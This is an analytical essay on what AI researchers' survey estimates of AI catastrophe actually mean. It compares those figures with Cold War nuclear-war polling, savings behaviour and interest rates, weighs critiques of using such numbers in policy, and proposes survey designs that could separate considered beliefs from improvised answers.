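Inferring researchers' beliefs from their behavior requires an assumption about how someone who believed the number would act. Bensinger took the 10% as a real belief and concluded that researchers were responding badly to it. Violet Hour also saw researchers responding calmly, but concluded that they didn't hold the belief. Researchers could also believe the number and have ordinary reasons to continue their work.

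### Why a believer might carry on

One researcher's work makes little difference to the total risk. Suppose she believes there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that 100,000 people, about as many as O'Donovan and colleagues emailed, contribute equally to that risk. If she resigned and nobody replaced her, the risk would fall from 5% to 4.99995%. Her own chance of dying would fall by one in two million, and hardly anyone would give up a career for that. Across eight billion people, though, her resignation would prevent 4,000 deaths on average, or 40 if colleagues took over 99% of her work. Staying in her job is therefore harder to explain if she cares as much about strangers as about herself.

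A researcher may also expect AI to do more good than harm. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those respondents still gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5%. Zhang and colleagues scored outcomes from 2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad. On that scale, a researcher whose answers match the medians, with the leftover 25% added to "neutral", has an expected score of +0.2. She would have to score extinction below −6, more than three times as bad as the best outcome is good, for her expected score to be negative. Many people would rate the death of everyone as worse than that, but a researcher could coherently disagree.

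The danger may also seem remote, since respondents' combined forecasts in 2023 put human-level machines decades away. Bensinger added that people tend to discuss extinction abstractly, as they might a myth or a novel, even when a smaller disaster close to home would horrify them.

Finally, people may be waiting for someone else to raise the alarm because nobody wants to be first. Each person then looks calm, and others take that as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. Bensinger thought this was slowing the field down, and that if a few people spoke frankly, others who were quietly worried might speak up too.

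### What respondents wanted to happen

AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Respondents could therefore favor a slowdown without giving up their jobs or worrying that rivals would overtake them, which removes two of the excuses for inaction.

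Only 5% of respondents chose "much slower" progress, while 30% chose "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". The 39% who wanted faster progress could all be among the 42% who gave the extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, so their preference need not conflict with the field's median 5% chance of disaster. The 35% who wanted slower progress are also about as numerous as the 38% who gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

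Grace and colleagues don't report whether these were the same people. If those who answered the speed question were typical, at least 23% of respondents must have given disaster a 5% chance or more without wanting AI to slow down. They may have thought that a delay wouldn't make AI any safer, or that too many people would die because it held up medical progress.

Another set of questions summarized the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. These answers make sense if respondents believe in the danger but think it is distant. They fit less well with a considered probability of 10% or more,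 because an important and unusually hard problem is worth starting on early.

Researchers' answers about other people's fears are harder to reconcile with a considered 5% estimate of catastrophe. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Since 58% of all respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5%, some must have given both answers. They might think the public fears the wrong things, such as robots that come to hate people, rather than loss of control. The question also didn't specify which people or which risks. Still, someone who seriously believed there was a 5% chance of extinction would have less reason than most to dismiss other people's worries.

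Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. This is consistent with respondents having thought carefully about a 5% chance of catastrophe, but it is weak evidence that they did. The definition of safety research covered any research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, so a researcher who worried only about deepfakes could answer the same way.

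As a group, respondents seem uneasy about AI but not alarmed. People could feel that way whether they had thought it through and settled on a 5% chance of catastrophe or had made up a small number to express their unease.

### People who expected nuclear war

During the Cold War, pollsters also asked ordinary people about the chance of a catastrophe. In Gallup polls at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the probability of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989 the share was 29%.

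The economist Joel Slemrod asked whether fear of nuclear war affected how much people saved, since someone who expects to die soon has less reason to save. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) added measures of how threatening the public found nuclear war to a standard statistical model of saving in the postwar United States. But many other things that affect a country's saving rate also changed over those decades.

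Surveys of individuals are better evidence. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to compare people's fear of nuclear war with their finances. Those who said war was more likely were less likely to be saving money rather than drawing down their savings. Their actual saving had changed less favourably, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The relationship held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, and they considered it consistent with evidence on national saving over time and across countries.

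This is the best reason to think that survey answers about a catastrophe can reflect something that guides behaviour, since answers invented on the spot would be unlikely to match people's savings. But the study had only 431 respondents, according to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). Some people may have been gloomy about everything in ways that the psychological measures missed, and others may have used the threat of war as an excuse not to save.

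The result also compares people with each other, so it doesn't establish that their saving matched the probabilities they gave. Someone who said 50% may have been more worried than someone who said 10%, and so saved less, without acting as if the chance of war were really 50%.

In most other ways, Americans' behaviour hardly reflected their numbers. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. Respondents to a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one third on average, and a Chicago survey found one half. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske pointed out that these people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, and that a cancer diagnosis with similar odds would upset most of them considerably.

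Yet they seldom worried about nuclear war, and Fiske summarized their actions as "Most people do nothing." They didn't join organizations, write to their representatives or sign petitions, although 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Fiske noted that most people take little part in politics on any subject and that there was no evidence they expected their actions to make a difference.

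AI researchers seem to behave similarly. Most of them support a policy that requires no sacrifice from them, and few seem to do much more. So their calm doesn't set them apart from other people who have given high probabilities of disaster. But many of them can choose to make AI safer through their work, an option Pittsburgh residents in 1983 didn't have with nuclear weapons, so they have less excuse for thinking they can't do anything.

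### Savings, jobs and bets

Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of AI researchers' probabilities with their savings. The Irish Times asked in September 2026 why anyone would pay into a pension given a forecast of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance should only reduce the value they place on $100 set aside for retirement to $90. An American aged 45 already has a more than 10% chance of dying before 65 from ordinary causes, and few treat that as a reason to do without a pension.

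People do change their plans when they are much surer of dying early. Chow and colleagues describe research on Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60. People who learned early in life that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. If the effect shrank in proportion to the probability, a 5% chance of dying that early would lower college completion by only 1.5 points, far too little to notice in a survey of a few hundred researchers.

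Worried researchers might even have reasons to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over work that people used to do, and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of this automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so anyone who expects this has good reason to save beforehand. A researcher with a large pension may therefore think that AI will never have much effect, or that it will make her skills worthless.

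Researchers' job choices are also ambiguous evidence of what they believe. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to warn of extinction, so he probably meant what he said. But someone who thinks his employer is behaving irresponsibly might resign whether he puts the risk at 2% or 60%. Hubinger, who puts it above 10%, stayed at Anthropic to work on making its systems safe. A high probability can therefore be a reason to leave or to stay, depending on where someone thinks he can do more good.

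Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and author of a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that for some people, talk of existential risk might be partly a marketing strategy. She also suggested that executives may overestimate how much their fortunes and bunkers would protect them. Such a person could believe there is a substantial chance of catastrophe and take the risk anyway, expecting others to bear most of it.

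Bets seem to be the most direct evidence, although a 5% belief in extinction would barely show up in bets on extinction itself. Some people bet on a related event instead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in an online essay that preceded their paper, mention that Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year US government bonds, which pays off if interest rates rise. They urged others who expect advanced AI soon to do the same if they truly believe it and do not hold "merely a belief in a belief".

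Christiano risked money on his bet, so it is good evidence that he expected AI to transform the economy, but it is weak evidence of how likely he thought doom was. Interest rates should rise if investors come to expect enormous growth, even if they see no danger.

### Interest rates and the end of the world

Chow and colleagues think interest rates can show what investors expect from AI. They begin with the Ramsey rule, named after the same Frank Ramsey who tied belief to action:

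*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *σ* measures how much people dislike being much richer at one time than at another. *ρ* measures how much less they value the future than the present, partly because they might not live to see it. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

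Extinction risk affects interest rates through *ρ*. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income won't change. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you expect to repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay it. You would want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%. If enough people thought like this, they would save less and borrow more, and rates would rise.

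The three economists put forecasts of AI into a model of this kind. They assumed a 2% to 4% chance each year that transformative AI would arrive, and a 15% chance that it would then kill everyone. If it didn't, the economy would grow by 30% a year. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. The economists concluded that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction soon, unless the market was badly wrong.

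In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin put the rate at 2.75%, the highest in more than 20 years but still within historical norms. He contrasted this with people in San Francisco who were moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, because they believed something like another industrial revolution was coming soon.

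However, the model predicts nearly the same rate whether transformative AI makes people rich or kills everyone. The rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance that everyone dies goes from 0% to 100%. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be almost 14 times as rich, and in the model an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to them as it is now. They would therefore have almost as little reason to save for that future as they would if they expected extinction.

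The model is also far too crude to test a belief like the researchers' 5%. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is 0.05% a year, which would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the interest rate even if every investor believed it. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. Low interest rates are evidence against widespread belief in a large, imminent danger, but not against belief in a small, long-run one.

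One reader of the essay rejected the inference altogether, for reasons similar to Violet Hour's doubts about researchers. The reader argued that market prices only combine what traders think, and that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". Others replied that traders don't need such a number, because anyone who spotted the mistake could make money from it and many people had an incentive to look. But an investor who is right too early can lose money for a long time, and another commenter pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off.

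Other objections concern the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that people might still want extra money in a much richer world if AI kept producing new things to buy. They also note that greater uncertainty about the future can lower rates by making people save as a precaution.

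*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. Investors seem to respond to news about AI, but the simple argument predicts that yields would rise.

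In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world where nothing is scarce, by 0.098 percentage points. The second reading can't describe investors who share the researchers' median view, because a single release can't reduce a 0.05% yearly risk of extinction by twice that amount. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations unrelated to extinction, such as AI enriching people who save a lot, or improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. They say their data can't show which explanation is right.

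### Many motives for the same act

People's actions rarely show what probability they believe, because beliefs and actions don't correspond one to one. Fiske describes research that sorted people by their attitude to nuclear war. "Hedonists" thought war was likely and concluded that they should enjoy themselves now. "Altruistic fatalists" also thought it quite possible, but concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. An observer who saw one of each might have guessed that only one expected a war.

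Comparing many people is more promising, because personal motives partly cancel out. AI Impacts could start with data it already has. If their answers reflect their beliefs, researchers who gave a 20% chance of extinction should want slower progress more often than those who gave 1%, and should be less inclined to blame other people's fears on misunderstanding. AI Impacts could then ask respondents what they have done because of AI, such as changing research topic, turning down a project, giving money to safety work or altering their savings. The analysis would have to allow for differences in income, age and general pessimism, as Russett and Slemrod's did.

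The comparison would be most useful among researchers who say they have thought about the subject a lot. If their numbers were unrelated to both what they want and what they do, it would be hard to argue that the numbers were considered beliefs. A strong connection would show that the numbers mean something, but not that they match the researchers' real credences. If people who write 10% act twice as worried as people who write 5%, their real credences might be 10% and 5%, or 1% and 0.5%.

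## How the survey results can be read and used

People cite the 5% to show that AI researchers are worried or to show that the danger is large. Whether it supports either claim depends on what respondents meant by it, and they may not all have meant the same kind of thing.

### What each reading leaves standing

If most respondents have thought the question through and believe the probabilities they gave, readers can take the results more or less at face value. The median is then the belief of the researcher in the middle, and the 38% to 51% who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance in 2023 think the danger is that large. Policymakers could treat the numbers as expert opinion, discounted as they see fit because the experts are guessing about something unprecedented.

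If most answers are constructed, the size of the numbers means little, because a researcher who writes 5% in a percentage box might write 1 in 500 on another form. Comparisons between groups that filled in the same form are more reliable. AI Impacts keeps its wording almost identical from round to round, so the wording probably doesn't explain why more respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance in 2024 than in 2023. If a similar mix of people answered both times, events between the two surveys had probably given researchers more reasons for worry to think of when they answered. Constructed answers can therefore show changes in how worried a field is, even if they don't show how much a government should spend.

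If most respondents have no credence about AI catastrophe, their numbers are evidence of neither worry nor confidence. Someone who has never thought about extinction from AI has not concluded that it won't happen, so a company couldn't fairly count her among the experts who consider the technology safe. The exception is the researcher Violet Hour describes, who dismissed the idea long ago without attaching a probability to it. She is confident that it won't happen, but her answer of 5% doesn't show that.

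### A hundred invented researchers

A real sample probably mixes these cases. Suppose that 100 researchers answer a survey, of whom 40 hold considered credences and 60 improvise a number on the spot:

| Answer | Considered | Improvised | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 5% | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| 10% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The median of all 100 answers is 5%, and the mean is 6.0%.

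Now the survey team changes the form to ask for "1 in X" after a list of rare events, as in the experiment that moved college graduates from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The 40 people with considered credences convert their figures to the new format without changing them. All 60 improvisers write one in a million. The median falls to one in a million and the mean to 2.6%. A newspaper could report that researchers had stopped worrying about AI, even though no considered belief had changed.

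The median falls so far because most respondents improvised. If instead 60 people held considered credences, spread evenly over the same four values, and 40 improvised, the new form would give a median of 0.1%. That is still a big drop, but 0.1% is a probability that some respondents actually hold.

The mean holds up better when the form changes, but it is of limited use because it depends heavily on the ten people who answered 20%. They contribute 2.0 of the remaining 2.6 percentage points. If they had written 5%, the mean on the new form would be 1.1%. Anyone who prefers the mean because improvised answers can't pull it to zero is therefore relying mostly on the most worried tenth of the sample.

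On the original form, 30 people gave at least 10%, and 20 of them were improvising. A real survey has only the last column of the table, so its readers can't subtract the improvised answers.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

The question became pressing in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers.

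Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such numbers should not guide governments. They say a forecaster has only a few ways to persuade a sceptic. She can count similar past cases, as a car insurer does, but there are none for extinction from AI. She can use a trustworthy model, as astronomers do when they combine records of small impacts with physics to estimate the danger from large asteroids, but nobody has such a model of advanced AI. That leaves her own judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

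A forecaster's good record is weak evidence that her judgment can be trusted on very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a probability below 1%. G would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G would differ on only about one question in 100. On a standard scoring rule, G's average score would be worse by less than 0.0001, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for there to be a 95% chance of seeing F come out ahead.

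That figure is for the case where F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. The conclusion still holds, because that is about 600 times as many as the persuasion tournament had. This matters for the survey because a researcher who regards 1% as the smallest number worth writing down is in G's position, and no one could detect this from a record of past forecasts.

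Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may build owes them an explanation, and that "a number of researchers felt that it was about 5%" is a poor one. They accept that careful forecasts with published reasons have some value, but say policymakers should ignore surveys that collect and aggregate researchers' estimates. In a preface to the essay's 2026 reissue, they wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous but were influencing policy more than ever. They added that they don't think forecasters mean to mislead anyone, and that they object only to forecasts of existential risk from AI. Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel.

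The engineer Jake Gold complains in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that when Anthropic's head of alignment science gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, journalists assume it is an expert estimate. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, and no field has a record of predicting one.

Véliz, the Oxford philosopher, writes in a passage quoted by The Irish Times that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", which suggests to her that they don't tell us much about the world. She also thinks the attention they get does harm, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to whoever promises to protect them. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of her book, she describes predictions as educated guesses at best and often "power plays in disguise". That suspicion is reasonable when an executive gives a figure on a podcast,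 but much less plausible for anonymous researchers filling in a form, who gain nothing by writing 20% instead of 2%.

Even an accurate probability may not help anyone decide what to do. Harford describes planners at a big maker of mainframe computers who forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been right, but they hadn't asked what kind of machine would supply the power, and it turned out to be laptops and game consoles. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), he similarly objects that the questions don't specify how humanity would die out. A 5% risk from engineered viruses calls for different laws than the same risk from uncontrollable systems.

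Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions need more support than they give. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. They also recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also work if the risk is high.

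### How exact a policymaker needs the number to be

Policymakers may not need to know whether the risk is 5% or 0.5%. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, whatever that chance is. On average, it would save 40 million of the eight billion people alive today if the chance is 5%, and 4 million if it is 0.5%. A government that would pay for the measure at the higher risk would very likely pay for it at the lower one. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania made the same point about risks of 2% and 17%.

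If the risk is one in a million, the same measure saves 800 people on average, and most governments could find better uses for the money. So the important thing to learn from researchers is whether they put the danger in the percentage range or thousands of times lower. A percentage box is worst at recording this difference, because few people who use one consider answers below 1%.

Another of Hanania's readers noticed a problem that affects even a carefully considered 5%. A researcher may give a low probability because she expects governments to step in. If governments then cite her figure as a reason not to act, it no longer applies. AI Impacts doesn't tell respondents what to assume about regulation, so some may have had strict laws in mind and others none.

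### The case for using them

Grace agrees with much of this. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she says it would often be better to study the dangers urgently and in more depth than to act on the exact numbers. She uses the answers mainly to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. In a *New Scientist* article, which the technology news site OODA Loop reproduces, she says the general belief in "a non-minuscule risk" is much more telling than the exact percentage. In the same article, the philosopher Émile Torres replies that surveys of AI experts have a poor record of predicting AI's future.

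Torres's reply doesn't affect Grace's main claim, which is about what researchers believe and would be true even if every one of them were wrong. Improvised answers matter more to that claim. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than others, so presumably at least half of them gave 5% or more. If the 10.3% who chose "a great deal" is right for the whole sample, that group had about 285 people, which implies that at least 140 researchers had thought hard about the subject and put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. Some will have been thinking about unemployment rather than extinction, but it would be very surprising if none of them believed their own answer. So some researchers are worried, but 140 people are only one in twenty of those who answered, and the claim that the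 typical researcher believes in a 5% risk needs much more support.

Grace also argues that governments can't avoid guessing. A minister who lets companies train ever more capable systems is betting that the danger is small, whether or not she writes down a probability. Grace thinks that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. She is right that the minister has to guess, but whether this favours the survey depends on how respondents arrived at their numbers. If a vision researcher made up her 5% in thirty seconds from a headline and a general feeling about technology, her guess is no better than the minister's.

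Many people object more fundamentally that an event that can happen only once has no probability. Scott Alexander argues against this in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Experts can sensibly say that people are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but the second is far less likely, and percentages let them express the difference. A percentage also doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% both for a coin you know is fair and for one you know is biased in an unknown direction. If someone who has never thought about a question says, "I don't know, seems unlikely, maybe 1%", Alexander thinks she has claimed no more than if she had stopped at "seems unlikely". Anyone who wants to know how much thought is behind the number can ask her.

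That works in conversation, but someone reading a survey median can't ask the respondents what they meant. Once "seems unlikely" has become "1%", other people can put it in a spreadsheet, average it with figures that took months to work out, and publish the result to one decimal place. Alexander's example is harmless for one speaker, but the same conversion can lead a survey to report a precise opinion that few respondents hold.

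He also says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%, though he thinks everybody knows enough to go lower. That starting point is doubtful, because by the same rule the person should give 50% each to extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, and a golden age, and only one of these can happen. The answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, and ESPAI's five boxes have the same problem.

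Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, but object to using these particular probabilities in policy. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to them by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasts partly because people can check afterwards who was right about AI progress. That is a good argument for forecasting AI's abilities, but it doesn't extend to extinction, for the reason F and G illustrate.

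### Unconsidered is not the same as unreliable

Critics often complain both that respondents don't think carefully about their answers and that the answers would be untrustworthy even if they did. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions, told Scientific American that he doubted whether most respondents analysed the risks carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly make the second complaint, but they also call the answers "made-up numbers", which sounds like the first.

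A carefully considered probability can still be wrong. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent months on their forecasts and wrote out their reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated it, though they believed their forecasts.

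A survey answer can also be accurate when the respondent hasn't thought about the question. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction by asteroid at one in a million only because that was the last number in a list of examples. Her answer would match Toby Ord's careful estimate even though she had no view of her own.

Survey designers can address unconsidered answers in ways such as asking better questions or analysing thoughtful respondents separately, but making considered forecasts more reliable takes better evidence about AI. Even a poor forecast is worth knowing about if researchers sincerely believe it, since it affects what they will work on and which rules they would support. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this when they write that forecasts mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI". If they are right, the survey results at least measure how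 worried researchers are.

### What gets lost in reporting

Journalists often report answers to one question as answers to another, most commonly by shortening "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". Some articles also get the statistics wrong. The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad. The 48% was a share of only the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and it counted those who gave *at least* 5%. Among all respondents the share was 58%, which FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) reported correctly, though its text also left out "at least". IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% median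 a mean, but the mean was 16.2%.

Even people who think about probability for a living can confuse the probability experts give an outcome with the share of experts who predict it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander wrote that 5% of the experts in the 2016 survey "predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". In fact, the median expert gave such an outcome a 5% chance, which is possible even if no expert predicted it.

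None of these errors concerns the difference between a stated probability and a belief, but they make it harder to see. "Scientists say there is a 5% chance" suggests a shared finding, like an estimate of the age of the Earth. "The middle answer was 5%, a quarter of respondents wrote 1% or less, and many had hardly thought about it" would suggest a show of hands. (The quarter comes from the 2024 round, where the middle answer was 10%, but the sentence would describe either.)

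Researchers can lose the meaning of their own questions as well. The 23% that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, first reported as the chance of "rapid" AI progress was the experts' prediction of how much of the panel would choose "rapid". The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. Put in round numbers, the example runs as follows. An expert believes there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she expects 90 of 100 panellists to say so. If it isn't, she expects 20 to say so anyway. On average she expects

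0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36

panellists to choose "rapid", so she should answer 36% if the institute scores her on squared error, as titotal says it does. If it scored her on the plain size of her error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. Her belief is 23% throughout.

Few panellists probably did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted that he had answered as if it asked for his own probability. The institute's team defended the question because they can check the panel's answer in 2030 and reward people for predicting it, whereas nobody can score a private opinion about whether progress was "rapid". They also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report because each of its five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it, which titotal accepted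 as a fair point. Titotal proposes asking experts first for their own probability and then for their prediction of the panel's answer.

### A survey that could tell the readings apart

The obvious question to add to ESPAI is whether respondents had a view before they took the survey, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers's experience shows why a yes or no answer wouldn't be enough. In January 2025 he recorded a conversation about extinction from AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of it. Gowers came with the argument that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone, and that it was far from clear AI wanted anything. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes such points as the bottom layer of the debate, because they come to mind first and have had well-known replies for years. He had been avoiding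 the subject, partly because he feared that if he came to believe in a 30% risk he would have to do something about it. He has since read much more and is still too uncertain to argue for any position.

In 2025 he could have truthfully told a survey that he already had a view and given a fluent reason for it. To find out how much thought was behind the view, an interviewer would have had to ask how he would answer the usual reply to that reason. Field has already collected researchers' nine most common objections. AI Impacts could let respondents pick the one closest to their own thinking, show them the usual reply, and ask whether they had seen it before and how they would answer it. It could do the same for worried respondents, using the standard reasons not to worry.

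The other additions are simple, and each should produce different results depending on what respondents have in mind:

| Addition | Considered credence | Constructed answer | No credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "no opinion" option | Few choose it | Some choose it | Most choose it |
| A range in place of one number | Similar range each time | Range that may miss the first number | Range as arbitrary as the number |
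| Two formats, some pages apart | Answers agree, or fall in one range | Answers shift, but people keep their order from least to most worried | Answers depend on the format alone |
| The same question weeks later | Little change | Scatter around a person's own average | No link with the first answer |
| Reasons | Specific, with replies to objections | One or two, often different next time | None, or unrelated to the number |

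No single row of the table is conclusive. People claim opinions they don't have, as the Cincinnati residents did about an imaginary act of government, and busy people may choose "no opinion" to save time. A follow-up question can distinguish people who chose "no opinion" because they are unsure how likely extinction is from those who have never considered it, similar to the distinction interviewers drew in the dementia study. The most informative results would come from people who pass or fail several tests.

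Asking for ranges would also solve a problem that paying for accuracy cannot. In a note to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scoring rules meant to elicit a person's true belief assume that she has only one. Suppose a researcher finds 0.1%, 1% and 20% equally reasonable. A scoring rule would reward her for reporting the mean, about 7%, though she might feel that the middle value, 1%, represents her opinion better. If asked for a range, she could answer 0.1% to 20% without having to choose a single number.

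AI Impacts should also tell respondents what to assume about regulation, or ask for one probability with strict international limits on AI and another without them. The difference between a respondent's two figures would be more useful to a government than either figure alone, because it would show how much she thinks the limits would reduce the risk.

Adding questions takes time, and respondents already give about twenty numbers in 16 minutes. AI Impacts could drop some of the timing questions for a random half of the sample and use the time for questions about extinction. The other half would get the old survey unchanged, continuing the series that began in 2016, and any difference between the halves would show how much the old form had influenced the answers. AI Impacts could then publish the extinction figures separately for respondents who already had a view before the survey. In the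 invented sample of 100, that would replace a median of 5% with 40 people split evenly between 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, showing deep disagreement rather than a typical opinion.

The main obstacle to collecting thousands of written reasons used to be the work of reading them. LEAP's team analysed 1.7 million words of written reasons from its first three surveys. If each of ESPAI's 2,778 respondents wrote fifty words, the total would be about 139,000 words, less than a tenth of that amount.
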